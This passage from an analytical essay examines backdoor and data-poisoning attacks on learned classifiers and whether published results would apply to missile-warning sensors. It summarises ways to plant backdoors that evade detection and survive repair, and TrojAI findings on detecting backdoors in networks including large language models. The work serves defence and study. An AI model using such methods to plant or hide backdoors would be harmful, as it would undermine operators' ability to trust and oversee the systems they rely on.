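Studies usually test either whether a defender can detect an attack or whether the attack survives a repair. Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that an attack must both evade detection and survive repair, and that these goals conflict. Poisoning many examples makes a backdoor hard to remove but easy to detect, while poisoning few avoids detection but lets the defender remove the backdoor with little effort, even without detecting it first.

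Detectability was measured as the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned network looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

| Images and attack | Poisoned images | Attack success | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, labels changed | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, labels changed | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, labels correct | 750 | 60% | 0.81 |
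| ImageNet, labels changed | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet, labels changed | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

The clean-label attack in the third row kept the labels correct, which hid it from a label check but required far more poisoned images. The resulting network was also easier to recognise as backdoored than one trained on changed labels with a similar attack success rate.

Their repair method retrains the network on a little trusted data, pushing its internal responses away from their old values while keeping its weights close to where they were. They reason that an attacker who only poisons data controls what the network learns but not which weights store it, so a clean network with similar weights probably exists. On CIFAR-10, with trusted data equal to 1% of the training set, the method cut the success rates of all six tested attacks to 4% or less and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2 points.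 After fine-pruning with the same data, the attack of Gu and colleagues still succeeded 69% of the time, and two others succeeded 100% of the time. Removing a backdoor planted with 10 images lowered accuracy by about 1 point, and removing one planted with 2,000 images lowered it by nearly 2.

Lukas and Kerschbaum also tried to defeat their own defences. One attack splits the trigger into eight pieces, shows the network one piece per training image, and uses several at once after training. It kept at least 35% of its success after the repair, but the backdoored network was easy to detect. The other attack requires control of training and stores the backdoor in a small, random subset of the weights. It kept a success rate of at least 75% with a detectability of no more than 0.66. An attacker who controls training can therefore largely avoid the trade-off between surviving repair and escaping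 detection. Several radio attacks, including those of Tang and colleagues and those on pre-trained models, require the same kind of control.

The evidence is also limited because the experiments vary the number of poisoned images but do not systematically vary the size or shape of the trigger. Each ImageNet detectability figure is based on a few networks. The trade-off has been observed but not proved, and a better detector or a cleverer attack would change it.

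In radio, noise should add another trade-off, since a weaker trigger is harder to notice but also harder for the network to recognise. Two of the attacks Salmi and Bogucka compared fit this. The fixed-pattern trigger succeeded more often than the random-noise trigger at every noise level they list, and all three defences detected it more easily. Their explanation-guided attack does not fit, because it was the most successful in heavy noise and also the hardest to detect. But its success in heavy noise is the least certain of their results, and they did not test whether any of the three attacks still works after the network is repaired.

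### What a negative scan establishes

A clean scan is only as informative as the scan's ability to detect the attack in question. Suppose 10 of 100 networks have a backdoor, and a scan flags 7 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 clean ones. Of the 84 networks that pass, 3 have a backdoor, so a network that passes has a 3.6% chance of having one, down from 10% before the scan.

Now suppose the attackers use a trigger that the scan cannot detect, so it flags backdoored and clean networks at the same rate: 1 of the 10 backdoored networks and 9 of the 90 clean ones. Of the 90 networks that pass, 9 have a backdoor, so the risk is still 10%. The defender cannot tell from the scan result which case applies.

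A Neural Cleanse score below 2 is evidence against a backdoor triggered by a single, small, added pattern, but only weak evidence against one triggered by a rotation or by a pattern that varies with the signal. A normal STRIP reading applies only to the signals the defender tested. Running several scans helps if they fail for different reasons, but in the radio tests STRIP also missed most of the triggers that Neural Cleanse missed.

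If an attacker controlled a network's training, the network may contain a backdoor even if every scan comes back negative. Lukas and Kerschbaum cite a proof that such an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor, although nobody knows how well that backdoor would survive a repair. A defender with some trusted data can therefore gain more by repairing or retraining a suspect network than by scanning it again.

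## What is public about learned launch detection and track classification

Outsiders have no access to missile-warning systems, so they cannot scan them for backdoors and must rely on released procedures, academic experiments and official announcements.

### From a bright spot to a warning

US Strategic Command described the US procedure in detail in an instruction it issued in September 2011 and released in redacted form in 2018. Hayes (2026) summarises the instruction in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* and warns that newer rules may have replaced it.

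Strategic Command divides warning into three tasks. Detection means recognising an event, such as a launch, against a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means using features such as location and direction to decide whether the event is a threat. Notification means sending the result to command centres.

Infrared satellites usually detect a launch first, from the heat of the missile's engine. A ground station combines their data into an event report, and an operator releases it. Early-warning radars then follow the missile, and their successive measurements form a track. If the missile may be headed for North America, staff at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command, compare the available information, and its commander assesses whether an attack is under way.

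The right-hand column of this table lists possible uses of a learned model, not confirmed ones.

| Stage | Task | Possible learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Tell a launch from other sources of heat | Classifier of infrared images or intensity curves |
| Tracking | Join measurements of the same object | Model that matches new measurements to existing tracks |
| Discrimination | Identify the object and decide whether it is a threat | Classifier of tracks, radar echoes or infrared curves |
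| Notification | Release a report | Model that ranks events for the operator |
| Assessment | Decide whether an attack is under way | Model that summarises evidence for the commander |

Strategic Command accepts that some false reports are unavoidable and treats the balance between false reports and missed events as adjustable. Warnings of an attack on North America are supposed to be unambiguous. Shorter-range missiles aimed at forces in a region leave less time to react, so regional commanders accept more false reports to get faster warnings.

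A learned detector would require the same choice, which is harder because launches are rare. Hayes says 6 to 20 missiles are typical of an uneventful shift at the US satellite control station. Suppose a detector examines 100,000 bright spots in a shift, of which 10 are launches, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Even if it catches every launch, it will raise about 110 alarms, and only 9% of them will be real.

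### Confirmation by infrared and radar

The main safeguard against false alarms is dual phenomenology, which means confirming a launch with two sensors that measure different physical effects. In the US system, these are infrared satellites and radar.

In an invented example, two types of sensor each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm during some period. If their errors are independent, the chance that both raise one is 1 in a million. But requiring both to detect a launch increases the number of missed launches. If each type misses 5% of launches, a system that requires both will miss 9.75%.

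Confirming an infrared detection with radar helps because the two sensors measure different things. Strategic Command also wants two infrared satellites to view the same missile from different angles, which helps to locate and identify it, but both measure heat, so the same misleading heat source could fool them both. Radar confirmation may also be unavailable in some places, since a sensor system can get Strategic Command's top coverage rating by covering 75% of a defined threat area.

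Machine learning could weaken this safeguard. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, from the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, describes Chinese interest in merging data from different sensor types and optimism that AI can tell real alarms from false ones. The foundation considers both a threat to dual phenomenology. One likely reason is that if one model receives all the data, a fault in it could cause a false alarm that both sensor types appear to support. Keeping a separate classifier for each sensor type would avoid this problem.

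Staff at the Missile Warning Center also check regional warnings and decide whether an event is real or false. In peacetime, the operator who releases a regional report must take two separate actions, such as pressing a button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander can require only one. The second action guards against accidental release, but it does not require the operator to check whether the sensor data are right.

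These rules require human decisions, but they date from 2011 and do not settle how much an operator should trust a learned model's label. An official US rule on this is hard to find.

### Classifying objects in space

Much of the published research on ballistic targets concerns the midcourse phase, when the engines have stopped and the warhead travels through space with decoys and debris. *An Overview of Sensors for Long Range Missile Defense* explains that without air resistance, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. A classifier therefore needs other information, such as how the object rotates or how much heat it gives off.

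Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Simulation and Time-Series Classification*, used infrared brightness over time. They divided each simulated object's surface into flat patches and added up the radiation that reaches an observer on the ground:

I(t) = τ(t) · Σ Lⱼ(t) · Aⱼ · max(0, cos αⱼ(t))

Patch j has area Aⱼ and radiance Lⱼ, which depends on temperature. The angle between the direction the patch faces and the direction to the observer is αⱼ. A patch facing away contributes nothing. The atmosphere lets through a fraction τ of the radiation.

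If τ is 0.7, a 2 m² patch with a radiance of 40 watts per square metre per steradian (the unit of solid angle) contributes 40 × 2 × 0.7 = 56 watts per steradian when it faces the observer. When it turns away by 60°, the cosine is 0.5 and the contribution falls to 28 watts per steradian. The brightness of a rotating object therefore rises and falls in a pattern that depends on its shape and motion.

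The dataset has eight classes, each a combination of a shape, such as a cone or cylinder, and a motion. An object either tumbles or precesses, meaning its axis circles like that of a leaning top. Each class has 640 examples, each made up of 2,000 brightness values over 80 seconds. The network's accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

All the data come from a simulation that leaves out the detector and the loss of brightness with distance. Wang, Song and colleagues also started every object at the same temperature and rotation phase. Real objects would vary more, so accuracy on real measurements could be considerably lower.

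### Combining several radars

*A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) simulates five radars observing a missile's warhead, decoys and debris between 540 and 820 seconds after launch. Two record how each object's radar cross section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar, changes over time. The other three have enough bandwidth to record range profiles. Each simulated profile combines 64 frequencies in steps of 15.625 MHz, which span 1 GHz, so each cell of the profile covers about 15 cm.

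Each radar has its own classifier. Before combining the classifiers' outputs, the system adds a score for "unknown" to each one, equal to 1 minus the highest class probability. If a classifier gives the four classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the score for "unknown" is 0.3. The system then divides all five scores by their total, 1.3, which gives 54%, 15%, 8% and 0% for the classes and 23% for "unknown". An uncertain classifier therefore contributes less evidence for any class.

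The system then weights each radar by how reliable its classifier was on similar training examples and how well its answer agrees with those of the other radars. A radar that gives an unusual answer therefore has less influence, but several radars with the same fault could outweigh the rest. Because all five sensors are radars, their agreement is not dual phenomenology.

Wei and colleagues assume that decoys precess like warheads but at a larger angle, while debris tumbles. *Classification of Space Objects by Using Deep Learning with Micro-Doppler Signature Images* describes decoys as tumbling like debris. Each assumption might hold for some decoys, but a network trained on simulated tumbling decoys may classify any precessing object as a warhead, and a high score on similar simulations would not reveal the mistake.

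The table compares these two studies with a third, *Classification and Recognition Method of Non-Cooperative Objects Based on Deep Learning*, which measured micro-Doppler signatures with a laser.

| Study | Input | Classes | Accuracy | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Song and colleagues | Infrared brightness over time | 8 combinations of shape and motion | 86.2% | All simulated |
| Wei and colleagues | Radar cross section over time, range profiles | 4 kinds of target | No figure in the abstract | All simulated |
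| *Classification and Recognition Method of Non-Cooperative Objects* | Laser micro-Doppler | Simple spinning shapes | Up to 100% | Simulation and a laboratory test |

The laboratory result shows that the laser method can work on a real sensor, but simple shapes on a bench are a much easier task than objects in space.

*Using a Kernel Adatron for Object Classification with RCS Data* (2010) applied an earlier type of learned classifier to simulated radar cross sections, with support from the US Army's space and missile command. The paper shows that the military was interested in such classifiers by 2010, but not that it put one into service.

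None of these experiments tests launch detection, where the main infrared source is a burning engine. Radar data are also scarcer soon after launch. *Space Target Classification Improvement by Generating Micro-Doppler Signatures Considering Incident Angle* gives a figure of 10 to 20 radar measurements while the engines are burning. It is unclear whether anyone has published a learned classifier tested on infrared recordings of real launches.

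### Machine learning in fielded systems

The US Space Force is replacing the software that processes its infrared warning data with a system called FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution). According to Space Operations Command, a warning squadron accepted a second part of FORGE for operations on September 23, 2025. The command expects it to make missile warning faster, more accurate and more resistant to cyberattack. Conventional software could make these improvements, so the announcement is not evidence that FORGE contains a learned classifier.

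In April 2025, Space Systems Command awarded SciTec a $259 million agreement to prototype further processing software. *Resilient MWT MEO Program Overview*, from the military communications association AFCEA, describes a planned architecture that uses FORGE with satellites in low, medium, geosynchronous and polar orbits. More satellites will produce more data, which gives the Space Force a reason to automate classification.

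A clear official statement that US missile warning uses machine learning is hard to find. Hayes writes that the modernised system "no doubt" includes various AI applications, but cites no source. His guess is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the software classifies launches or does something less critical, such as scheduling maintenance.

### TrojAI

The largest public test of backdoor detectors took place in TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020 and covered networks for image classification, language, cybersecurity and reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), does not list radar or infrared models among the areas covered.

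TrojAI avoided a weakness of the radio studies, in which the designers of an attack also tested the defences. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology trained clean and backdoored networks and kept some of them secret. Research teams submitted detectors as sealed software packages, which ran on the secret networks without an internet connection. IARPA published the results on a leaderboard and released datasets for other researchers.

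The teams mainly used weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis checks a network's weights for unusual statistics. It is fast and worked best on small networks when the detector could learn from similar networks, both clean and backdoored. Trigger inversion reconstructs a possible trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. It needs more computation but was arguably the most successful method, especially on larger networks.

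TrojAI detectors often failed on a different kind of data, and changes in training settings, such as the learning rate, also affected them. Adapting one to radar or infrared data would therefore probably require developing and testing it again. The detectors also flagged some clean networks because those networks had learned misleading shortcuts from their training data, which resembles the problem with backgrounds in MSTAR.

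Reese and colleagues tested whether detectors can find weaker backdoors, noting that an attacker with many opportunities to use a trigger may not need it to work every time. They used the same measure of detectability as Lukas and Kerschbaum. For networks that answer questions about a text, weakening the backdoor typically reduced the score by less than 0.05. For large language models, the four best detectors had perfect scores on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with weaker backdoors, their scores varied widely, and the lowest was close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result shows that detectors with perfect scores on strong backdoors may not score as well on weak ones.

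Reese and colleagues also consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem. Available methods can make a trigger less effective, but the defender cannot be sure that nothing remains.

### SABER

The US defence research agency DARPA aims to form a team that attacks military AI systems in realistic conditions through its SABER programme. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) lists the test systems as a ground vehicle with cameras and lidar and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. The team must consider effects on several sensors, and DARPA will vary how much the team knows about the system it attacks.

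This should help show how an attack's success depends on the attacker's access, which dataset experiments leave open. The thermal camera also makes the drone somewhat relevant to infrared sensing, but recognising objects near a drone is a different task from detecting launches from orbit. The FAQ describes plans for these tests and gives no results.

According to DARPA, researchers have confirmed the risks of poisoning and evasion in simulations and controlled physical tests, but nobody has demonstrated the attacks in operational settings, so the risks to deployed military systems remain largely unknown. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages DARPA's SABER program, says in a separate DARPA account that there is no well-developed way to assess AI systems already on the battlefield for these weaknesses.

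### Evidence of real poisoning

Reese and colleagues state that hidden triggers are not currently seen in use outside research, but they describe related incidents. Spammers have tried to shift what Gmail's filter accepts by gradually changing their messages, and attackers have uploaded models containing malicious code to a public repository. An intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly sabotaged a model's training. None of these incidents involved a military sensor or a confirmed backdoor trigger.

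The attacks on radio signals, radar images and time series described in earlier sections did not target launch-detection models or classifiers of missile tracks either. Governments may have tested attacks on these models in secret. They would have good reason not to publish the results, which could reveal how a warning system works and where it is weak.

Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to notice a poisoned model in service. Strategic Command removed its ten measures of warning performance from the released instruction, and Hayes found no current public figures for how many events the system detects and dismisses each day. Without this information, outsiders could not tell whether a model had started making more mistakes. Even the operator might see nothing unusual until an attacker used the trigger.

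A lack of public reports is weak evidence that no poisoning has occurred. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 4% chance that someone has poisoned a fielded model, and that only one such case in 20 would become public. The lack of reports should lower the estimate only to about 3.8%. Secrecy is not evidence of poisoning either, since a government would keep a clean model just as secret.

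## How far the results carry over to warning sensors

An attack success rate describes only what happens after someone has poisoned the model and the trigger has reached it. For a backdoor to affect a missile-warning system, four assumptions would have to hold:

- An attacker has access to the training data, the labels or the model.
- Something produces the trigger at the sensor.
- The trigger survives the filtering and tracking that come before classification.
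- The wrong label changes the assessment that reaches commanders, and not only the output of one model.

Several assumptions can each be plausible but unlikely to all hold. If each of the four assumptions here had a 50% chance of holding when the earlier ones held, all four would hold about 6% of the time. The 50% is only an illustration, since nobody has published real figures for a warning system. The assumptions would also be more likely to hold if an attacker chose a target because it met them. The evidence for each assumption is more informative than a combined probability.

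### What each study let the attacker do

Most experiments grant the attacker some of these conditions from the start. The table shows which of four powers the main studies assumed.

| Study | Alter training data | Alter labels | Control training | Alter or transmit inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, rotation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, as the transmitter |
| Zhao and colleagues, RF fingerprinting | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, in stored recordings |
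| Huang, Liu and Wang, hidden backdoor | Yes | No | No | Yes, by a second transmission |
| *RF Domain Backdoor Attack on Signal Classification via Stealthy Trigger*, labels changed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, inside the receiver |
| The same study, labels kept | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, inside the receiver |
| Salmi and Bogucka, amplifier | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes, by a second transmission |
| Salmi and Bogucka, explanation-guided | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, before transmission |
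| *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* | No | No | Pre-trained model only | Yes |
| Hou and colleagues, shared training | One client's | One client's | One client's | Yes, in stored images |
| Jiang and colleagues, victim trains | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, in stored series |
| Dong and colleagues, TrojanTime | No | No | Alters the finished model | Yes, in stored series |
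| Bi and colleagues, metal reflector | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with a real object |

(The amplifier paper describes the attacker as training the backdoored model, although the attack seems to need only poisoned data. The stealthy-trigger paper has the attacker compromise a transmitter in one passage and the receiver in another.)

All twelve attackers in the table can affect the model's inputs, because a backdoor does nothing without its trigger. Eight can also change at least some labels, and five control some part of training or alter the model itself. A result that depends on control of training has little relevance to a developer who trains models in-house, however high the success rate. The hidden backdoor appears to require the least, but its attacker also has to know the network the victim builds on.

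### Access to data, labels or the model

Anyone can download RadioML or MSTAR, so the researchers did not have to show that an attacker could reach the data, but recordings from warning sensors are not public. Salmi and Bogucka argue that editing a finished dataset is often impractical even in an ordinary organisation with good security. The attacker has to get past monitoring, and defenders who notice suspicious activity may restore a clean copy of the data and the model. The organisation may also store its data in normalised form, which makes the attack harder.

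These obstacles to an attack should be larger for classified data, but some are less reliable than others. Restoring a clean copy works only if someone notices the tampering and has a copy from before it happened. Normalisation is a weak barrier because scaling a signal to a standard energy does not remove a phase rotation added by an attacker.

An attacker who cannot access the training data can still plant a backdoor through access to the model, as in TrojanTime and the attack on pre-trained fingerprinting models. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) cites earlier work in which a backdoor survived transfer learning, where an existing model is retrained for a new task. How relevant these attacks are to a warning system depends on whether its developers use outside models or training services, which is not public.

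The shortage of launch recordings gives developers a reason to rely on simulations and borrowed models, whose origins they may not be able to check fully. But a small set of recordings is easier to guard and inspect. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu argue that radio classifiers are vulnerable partly because receivers sample so fast that nobody inspects the training examples by hand. That argument doesn't apply to a few hundred launches, which analysts could check one by one against an independent list. Developers can also rerun a simulator and compare its output with the stored files, which would expose later changes to the files but not a fault in the simulator.

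These attacks assume that the attacker has access, and this assumption has the least public evidence for or against it. No published study shows that an outsider could get that access, and the controls meant to prevent it are not public.

### Why poisoning rates do not carry over

Many radio and time-series experiments poison 5% or 10% of the training data. If a developer has 100,000 recordings, of which 200 show launches, 5% of the whole set is 5,000 recordings, 25 times the number that show launches.

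A poisoning rate of 5% can describe an impossible attack, an obvious one or a very small one. If it means 5% of the whole set, the attacker has to poison 5,000 recordings. An attacker could not alter 5,000 launch recordings, because only 200 exist. Labeling 5,000 other recordings "launch" would enlarge that class from 200 to 5,200 and make 96% of its labels false, which a developer would notice by counting the launches. If 5% instead means 5% of the launch class, it is 10 recordings, or 0.01% of the whole set.

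The number of poisoned examples does not carry over reliably either. Lukas and Kerschbaum needed only 20 poisoned images, or 0.04% of the training set, for a reliable attack on CIFAR-10, but 100 were far too few on ImageNet. These results do not show whether ten poisoned recordings in 100,000 would be enough for an attack to succeed.

Launches are so rare in this dataset that a model that always answers "no launch" would be right 99.8% of the time, so developers commonly give rare examples more weight. If both classes count equally in the loss, each launch recording has the weight of 499 others. Ten altered launch recordings then carry 2.5% of the total weight, although they make up only 0.01% of the file. The rate ρ in the training objective is the weighted one, so a developer who assesses the risk from the unweighted rate would underestimate ρ by a factor of 250.

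Wang and colleagues give a mathematical reason to distrust a rate on its own. One of their theorems bounds the poisoned model's expected loss on triggered inputs:

R_trigger ≤ R_poisoned / ρ + C · (h / ρ)^α

R_poisoned is the model's expected loss on data drawn from the poisoned mixture. The quantity h measures how much of the clean data lies far along the trigger's direction, so it is small when triggered and clean inputs are well separated. C and α are constants that depend on the loss function, with α between 0 and 1.

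If R_poisoned is 0.001, the first term is 0.02 at a poisoning rate of 5%, which allows the attack to work very well. At a rate of 0.01%, the term is 10, which exceeds the largest possible loss if losses run from 0 to 1, so the bound does not determine whether the attack succeeds or fails.

Wang and colleagues leave open the case of a very small ρ and conjecture that the answer depends on the clean data and the learning algorithm. They mention nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by a vote among the most similar training examples. If the classifier uses 25 neighbours, an attacker needs at least 13 of them to be poisoned, so ten poisoned recordings could never decide the label. If it uses five, three poisoned recordings could be enough.

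The strength of the trigger also matters. Wang and colleagues tested a square patch in the corner of CIFAR-10 images. The attack succeeded 87% of the time at a pixel value of 15 on a scale of 0 to 255, and 99% of the time at 30. They also prove that, for clean data with a Gaussian distribution, the squared size of a successful trigger has to grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of training examples. Going from 1,600 examples to 100,000 would raise the required size by about a quarter, other things being equal. Launch recordings are not Gaussian, and the proof assumes a fixed poisoning rate, so the result suggests the direction of the effect but not its size.

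### Producing the trigger at the sensor

Camera experiments show that physical triggers can be sensitive to viewing conditions. *Detector Collapse* (2024) attacked networks that detect objects for self-driving cars. The researchers recorded a physical trigger from 1 to 5 m away and at angles from 15° to 165°, taking 100 consecutive frames in each region. The success of a fixed pattern fell significantly as distance and angle changed.

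They then trained the backdoor to respond to the general features of a basketball, and report that it no longer depended on a fixed pattern. But an everyday object can appear by chance while the developer is testing the model, and the resulting error may reveal the backdoor.

A satellite in geosynchronous orbit is about 36,000 km above the Earth, and a distant heat source may cover only a pixel or two of its images, so shape-based triggers such as stickers and patches have no counterpart there. A curve of brightness over time contains more information, but Jiang and colleagues argue that a time series leaves little room to hide a trigger. Cloud, viewing direction and the sensor's own response would also alter the trigger signal.

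Researchers who test physical triggers also have the advantage of seeing how the classifier responds and adjusting the trigger. Bi and colleagues, for example, could move their reflector and measure the result. An outsider cannot observe a warning model's output and would have to rely on a substitute model that might differ from it in unknown ways.

The evidence is weaker still for radar images. Zeng and colleagues used altered pixels as triggers, which shows that a network can learn such triggers but not that a real scene could produce them.

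### Filtering and tracking

Sensor systems process their measurements before classifying them. In both of Salmi and Bogucka's simulations, the receiver runs an algorithm that estimates and removes distortion from the transmitter's power amplifier. This algorithm could remove the trigger in the amplifier attack, because that trigger is amplifier distortion. The simulation passes the poisoned training signals through the algorithm but adds the trigger directly to the test signals, so the result does not show that the trigger would survive the algorithm in a real attack.

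The explanation-guided attack is a better test in this respect. Salmi and Bogucka report that most of its triggered signals still fool the classifier after passing through a simulated amplifier, a channel with three echo paths and three rounds of distortion removal. But the distortion-removal algorithm is not designed to remove this trigger, which is a pattern added before the amplifier rather than distortion caused by it. Such a filter alone is not a defence, because it may leave a trigger largely intact if it was designed for another purpose.

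A learned tracker can itself be the target of a backdoor attack, although tracking might help to reject a false detection that does not fit the frames around it. *Towards invisible backdoor attacks on multi-object tracking via suppressed feature learning* (2026) reports an attack on learned multi-object trackers. The attack significantly degraded both trackers that detect the objects in each frame and then link the detections, and trackers that do both jointly.

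An attack that degrades a tracker does not necessarily let the attacker choose its output, and a missile tracker can use physics that most video trackers cannot. Above the atmosphere, an object whose engine has stopped follows a path set by gravity, so conventional software can reject a track that does not. This check protects the track more than the object's label, because a balloon and a warhead can follow the same path.

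Developers may also compress a model before installing it. Scharf and colleagues compressed their tensor network by discarding its least important components first. A model trained on unaltered MSTAR images kept its accuracy when compressed to about 75% of its original size, and was still 97.11% accurate at about 47%. They do not report compressing the models that had planted shortcuts. The planted pixel had by far the highest entropy in its model, so a method that discards the least important information first would probably keep it.

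### Repeated looks at the same object

A warning sensor usually observes an object many times, and a system can combine the results. Suppose it classifies five looks and takes a majority vote, and the trigger works on each look with probability p. If the looks are independent, the trigger wins the vote with probability

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The terms are the probabilities of success on exactly three, four and five looks. For p = 0.7, they are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so P is 84%. For p = 0.4, they are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, so P is 32%. Voting makes the more likely outcome of a single look even more likely, so it would protect against an unreliable trigger but make a fairly reliable one more effective. Both values of p are realistic for experiments, since the rates that Salmi and Bogucka list for three attacks range from 22.7% to 80.5%.

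Successive looks are unlikely to be independent when the same model repeatedly processes the same trigger. A network normally gives the same output for the same input, and successive looks differ only through noise and gradual changes in distance, angle and brightness. The conditions that made the trigger work or fail on the first look will therefore mostly still be present on the second. In the extreme case, the trigger works on every look at a given object or on none.

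| Success on one look | Majority of five, independent looks | Majority of five, all looks succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 70% |
| 40% | 32% | 40% |

Real cases probably lie in between. Suppose viewing conditions are good for the trigger in 60% of encounters and poor in the other 40%, and that it works on 90% of looks in good conditions and 40% in poor ones. The average is still 70% per look. A majority vote then succeeds 99% of the time in good conditions and 32% in poor ones, or 72% overall. This is close to the 70% for a single look and well below the 84% that the formula for independent looks gives.

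The tests by Bi and colleagues suggest this kind of dependence, because their trigger's success depended partly on where the person stood, which changes little from one moment to the next.

Whether the looks are independent matters more under a stricter rule. If a system accepts a label only when all five looks agree, a trigger that succeeds on 70% of looks would pass 17% of the time if the looks are independent, but 70% of the time if it always succeeds or fails on all five together. A developer who wrongly assumed independence would greatly overestimate the protection this rule provides.

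### Missed launches and false alarms

Salmi and Bogucka treat an attack success rate above 90% as enough to disrupt modulation classification, a threshold they attribute to Davaslioglu and Sagduyu. This threshold suits a receiver that acts directly on the label. A warning system compares several sources, so a wrong label may not change its final assessment, and the effect depends on which error the classifier makes.

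In a hypothetical example, two types of sensor each miss 5% of launches and have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm in a given period. Each type has its own model, and their ordinary errors are independent. One of the models contains a backdoor that causes the error the attacker intended 90% of the time when the trigger is present.

| Rule for reporting a launch | Chance of missing the launch, backdoor hides launches | Chance of a false alarm, backdoor imitates launches |
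|---|---|---|
| Either sensor type is enough | 4.5% | 90% |
| Both sensor types must agree | 91% | 0.09% |

Requiring both sensors to agree makes a false alarm from one faulty model very unlikely, but it lets the same model block a genuine warning. Accepting a warning from either sensor has the opposite effect. If one model receives the data from both sensor types, a backdoor in it could cause either error about 90% of the time under either rule.

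Real warning is less mechanical than this example. NORAD staff compare the available reports, so they can still notice a launch that only one type of sensor detects. The example shows why confirmation by a second sensor is a strong safeguard against false alarms but not, by itself, against missed launches.

Human review is also better at catching false alarms than missed launches. An operator can compare a false alarm with other information, though perhaps with only minutes to do so, but a missed launch leaves the operator nothing to review. Checking a random sample of rejected events would help only slightly. If a detector rejects 100,000 bright spots in a shift and people check 200 of them, the chance that they check a particular missed launch is 0.2%. A separate sensor that detects the missile later is a better safeguard, although it leaves less time to respond.

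The attacker's control over the signal also differs. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu's attacker transmits the signal that the receiver misclassifies. A state that launches a missile has much less influence on what sensors record, because the engine largely determines the heat. In a false alarm there is no missile, so some other source would have to resemble a launch closely enough to pass both the learned model and any conventional checks.

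The consequences also depend on what the model does. A backdoor in a track classifier might make it mislabel an object after the system has detected the launch. The earlier infrared report would remain, but the wrong label could affect the judgement of how serious the threat is.

### Arguments for and against transfer

The similarity between networks is a strong argument that the results carry over to warning sensors. Salmi and Bogucka tested the explanation-guided attack against a fully connected, a convolutional and a recurrent network, and it succeeded about equally often against all three. The convolutional network was slightly more vulnerable at very low signal-to-noise ratios and slightly less vulnerable above 10 decibels. Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to the separation between clean and triggered data, which is not specific to any sensor. A launch detector built from ordinary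 network layers could probably learn a trigger as well.

Scarce data would make the resulting damage hard to measure. Scharf and colleagues point out that, without clean data for comparison, they could not have used accuracy to tell whether their network relied on the planted pixel. A developer who holds back 20% of 200 launch recordings for testing has 40, so a single error changes the measured accuracy on launches by 2.5 percentage points. The developer could not distinguish a small loss of accuracy, which might reveal tampering in a larger dataset, from chance. Available scans for backdoors are also unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of data.

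The main argument against the results carrying over to warning sensors is that the sensors' training data are secret, which makes a trigger harder to design as well as to plant. The attacker in the explanation-guided study uses the training set to choose both the position and the values of the trigger. According to the theory of Wang and colleagues, a trigger of a given size works best in a direction where the clean data vary little. An attacker who has never seen the clean data would have to guess that direction.

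Differences between sensors also make transfer less likely. An infrared brightness curve has no carrier phase that an attacker could rotate and no radar speckle in which to hide a pattern. Results from radio signals and radar images do not show how large a trigger in such a curve would have to be, or whether it could go unnoticed. The use of several sensor types and human review also limits the effect of one faulty model, mainly for false alarms.

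The arguments for and against carrying the results over to warning sensors mostly concern different assumptions, so they do not cancel out. The arguments in favour suggest that a warning model would probably learn a backdoor if someone poisoned it, and that the developer might not notice. That alone gives a developer good reason to protect the training process. However, the opposing arguments make it doubtful that an outsider could poison the model, deliver the trigger and change the final assessment. Neither set of arguments supports applying a published success rate to a fielded system.

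### Defensive tests on unclassified data

Researchers could test the weakest assumptions without data from warning sensors. Standard trigger patterns from published image studies are enough for comparing defences. Each test should include an unpoisoned model. One group should prepare the models and another should defend them, as in the TrojAI programme.

Researchers could test whether checking labels protects rare classes from poisoning by using public satellite images of wildfires, with fires making up 0.2% of the examples. They would vary how many of the fire labels a second source confirms, and measure how much checking it takes to bring the attack success rate down to that of the unpoisoned model. They would report the poisoning rate as a share of the dataset, of the rare class and of the weighted loss. The result would show whether checking every rare example is enough, or whether developers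 also have to check the common ones.

Researchers could use the SAMPLE dataset, which pairs simulated and measured radar images of the same vehicles, to test whether a little trusted data exposes a fault in a simulated training set. They would plant a known feature in the simulated images, train a network on them, and test it on a few measured images. They could also check whether the entropy maps of Scharf and colleagues still reveal the feature when it lies on the vehicle, and whether it survives compression. They would need a second network trained on unaltered simulations for comparison, because accuracy usually drops from simulated to measured data even when the simulations are unaltered.

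Recorded sequences from an ordinary radar or camera would be enough to measure the dependence between looks. Researchers would compare the observed result of a five-look vote with the formula for independent looks, first with one model and then with several models trained on separately collected data. Voting among several models adds real protection if they fail at different times, but little if they fail together.

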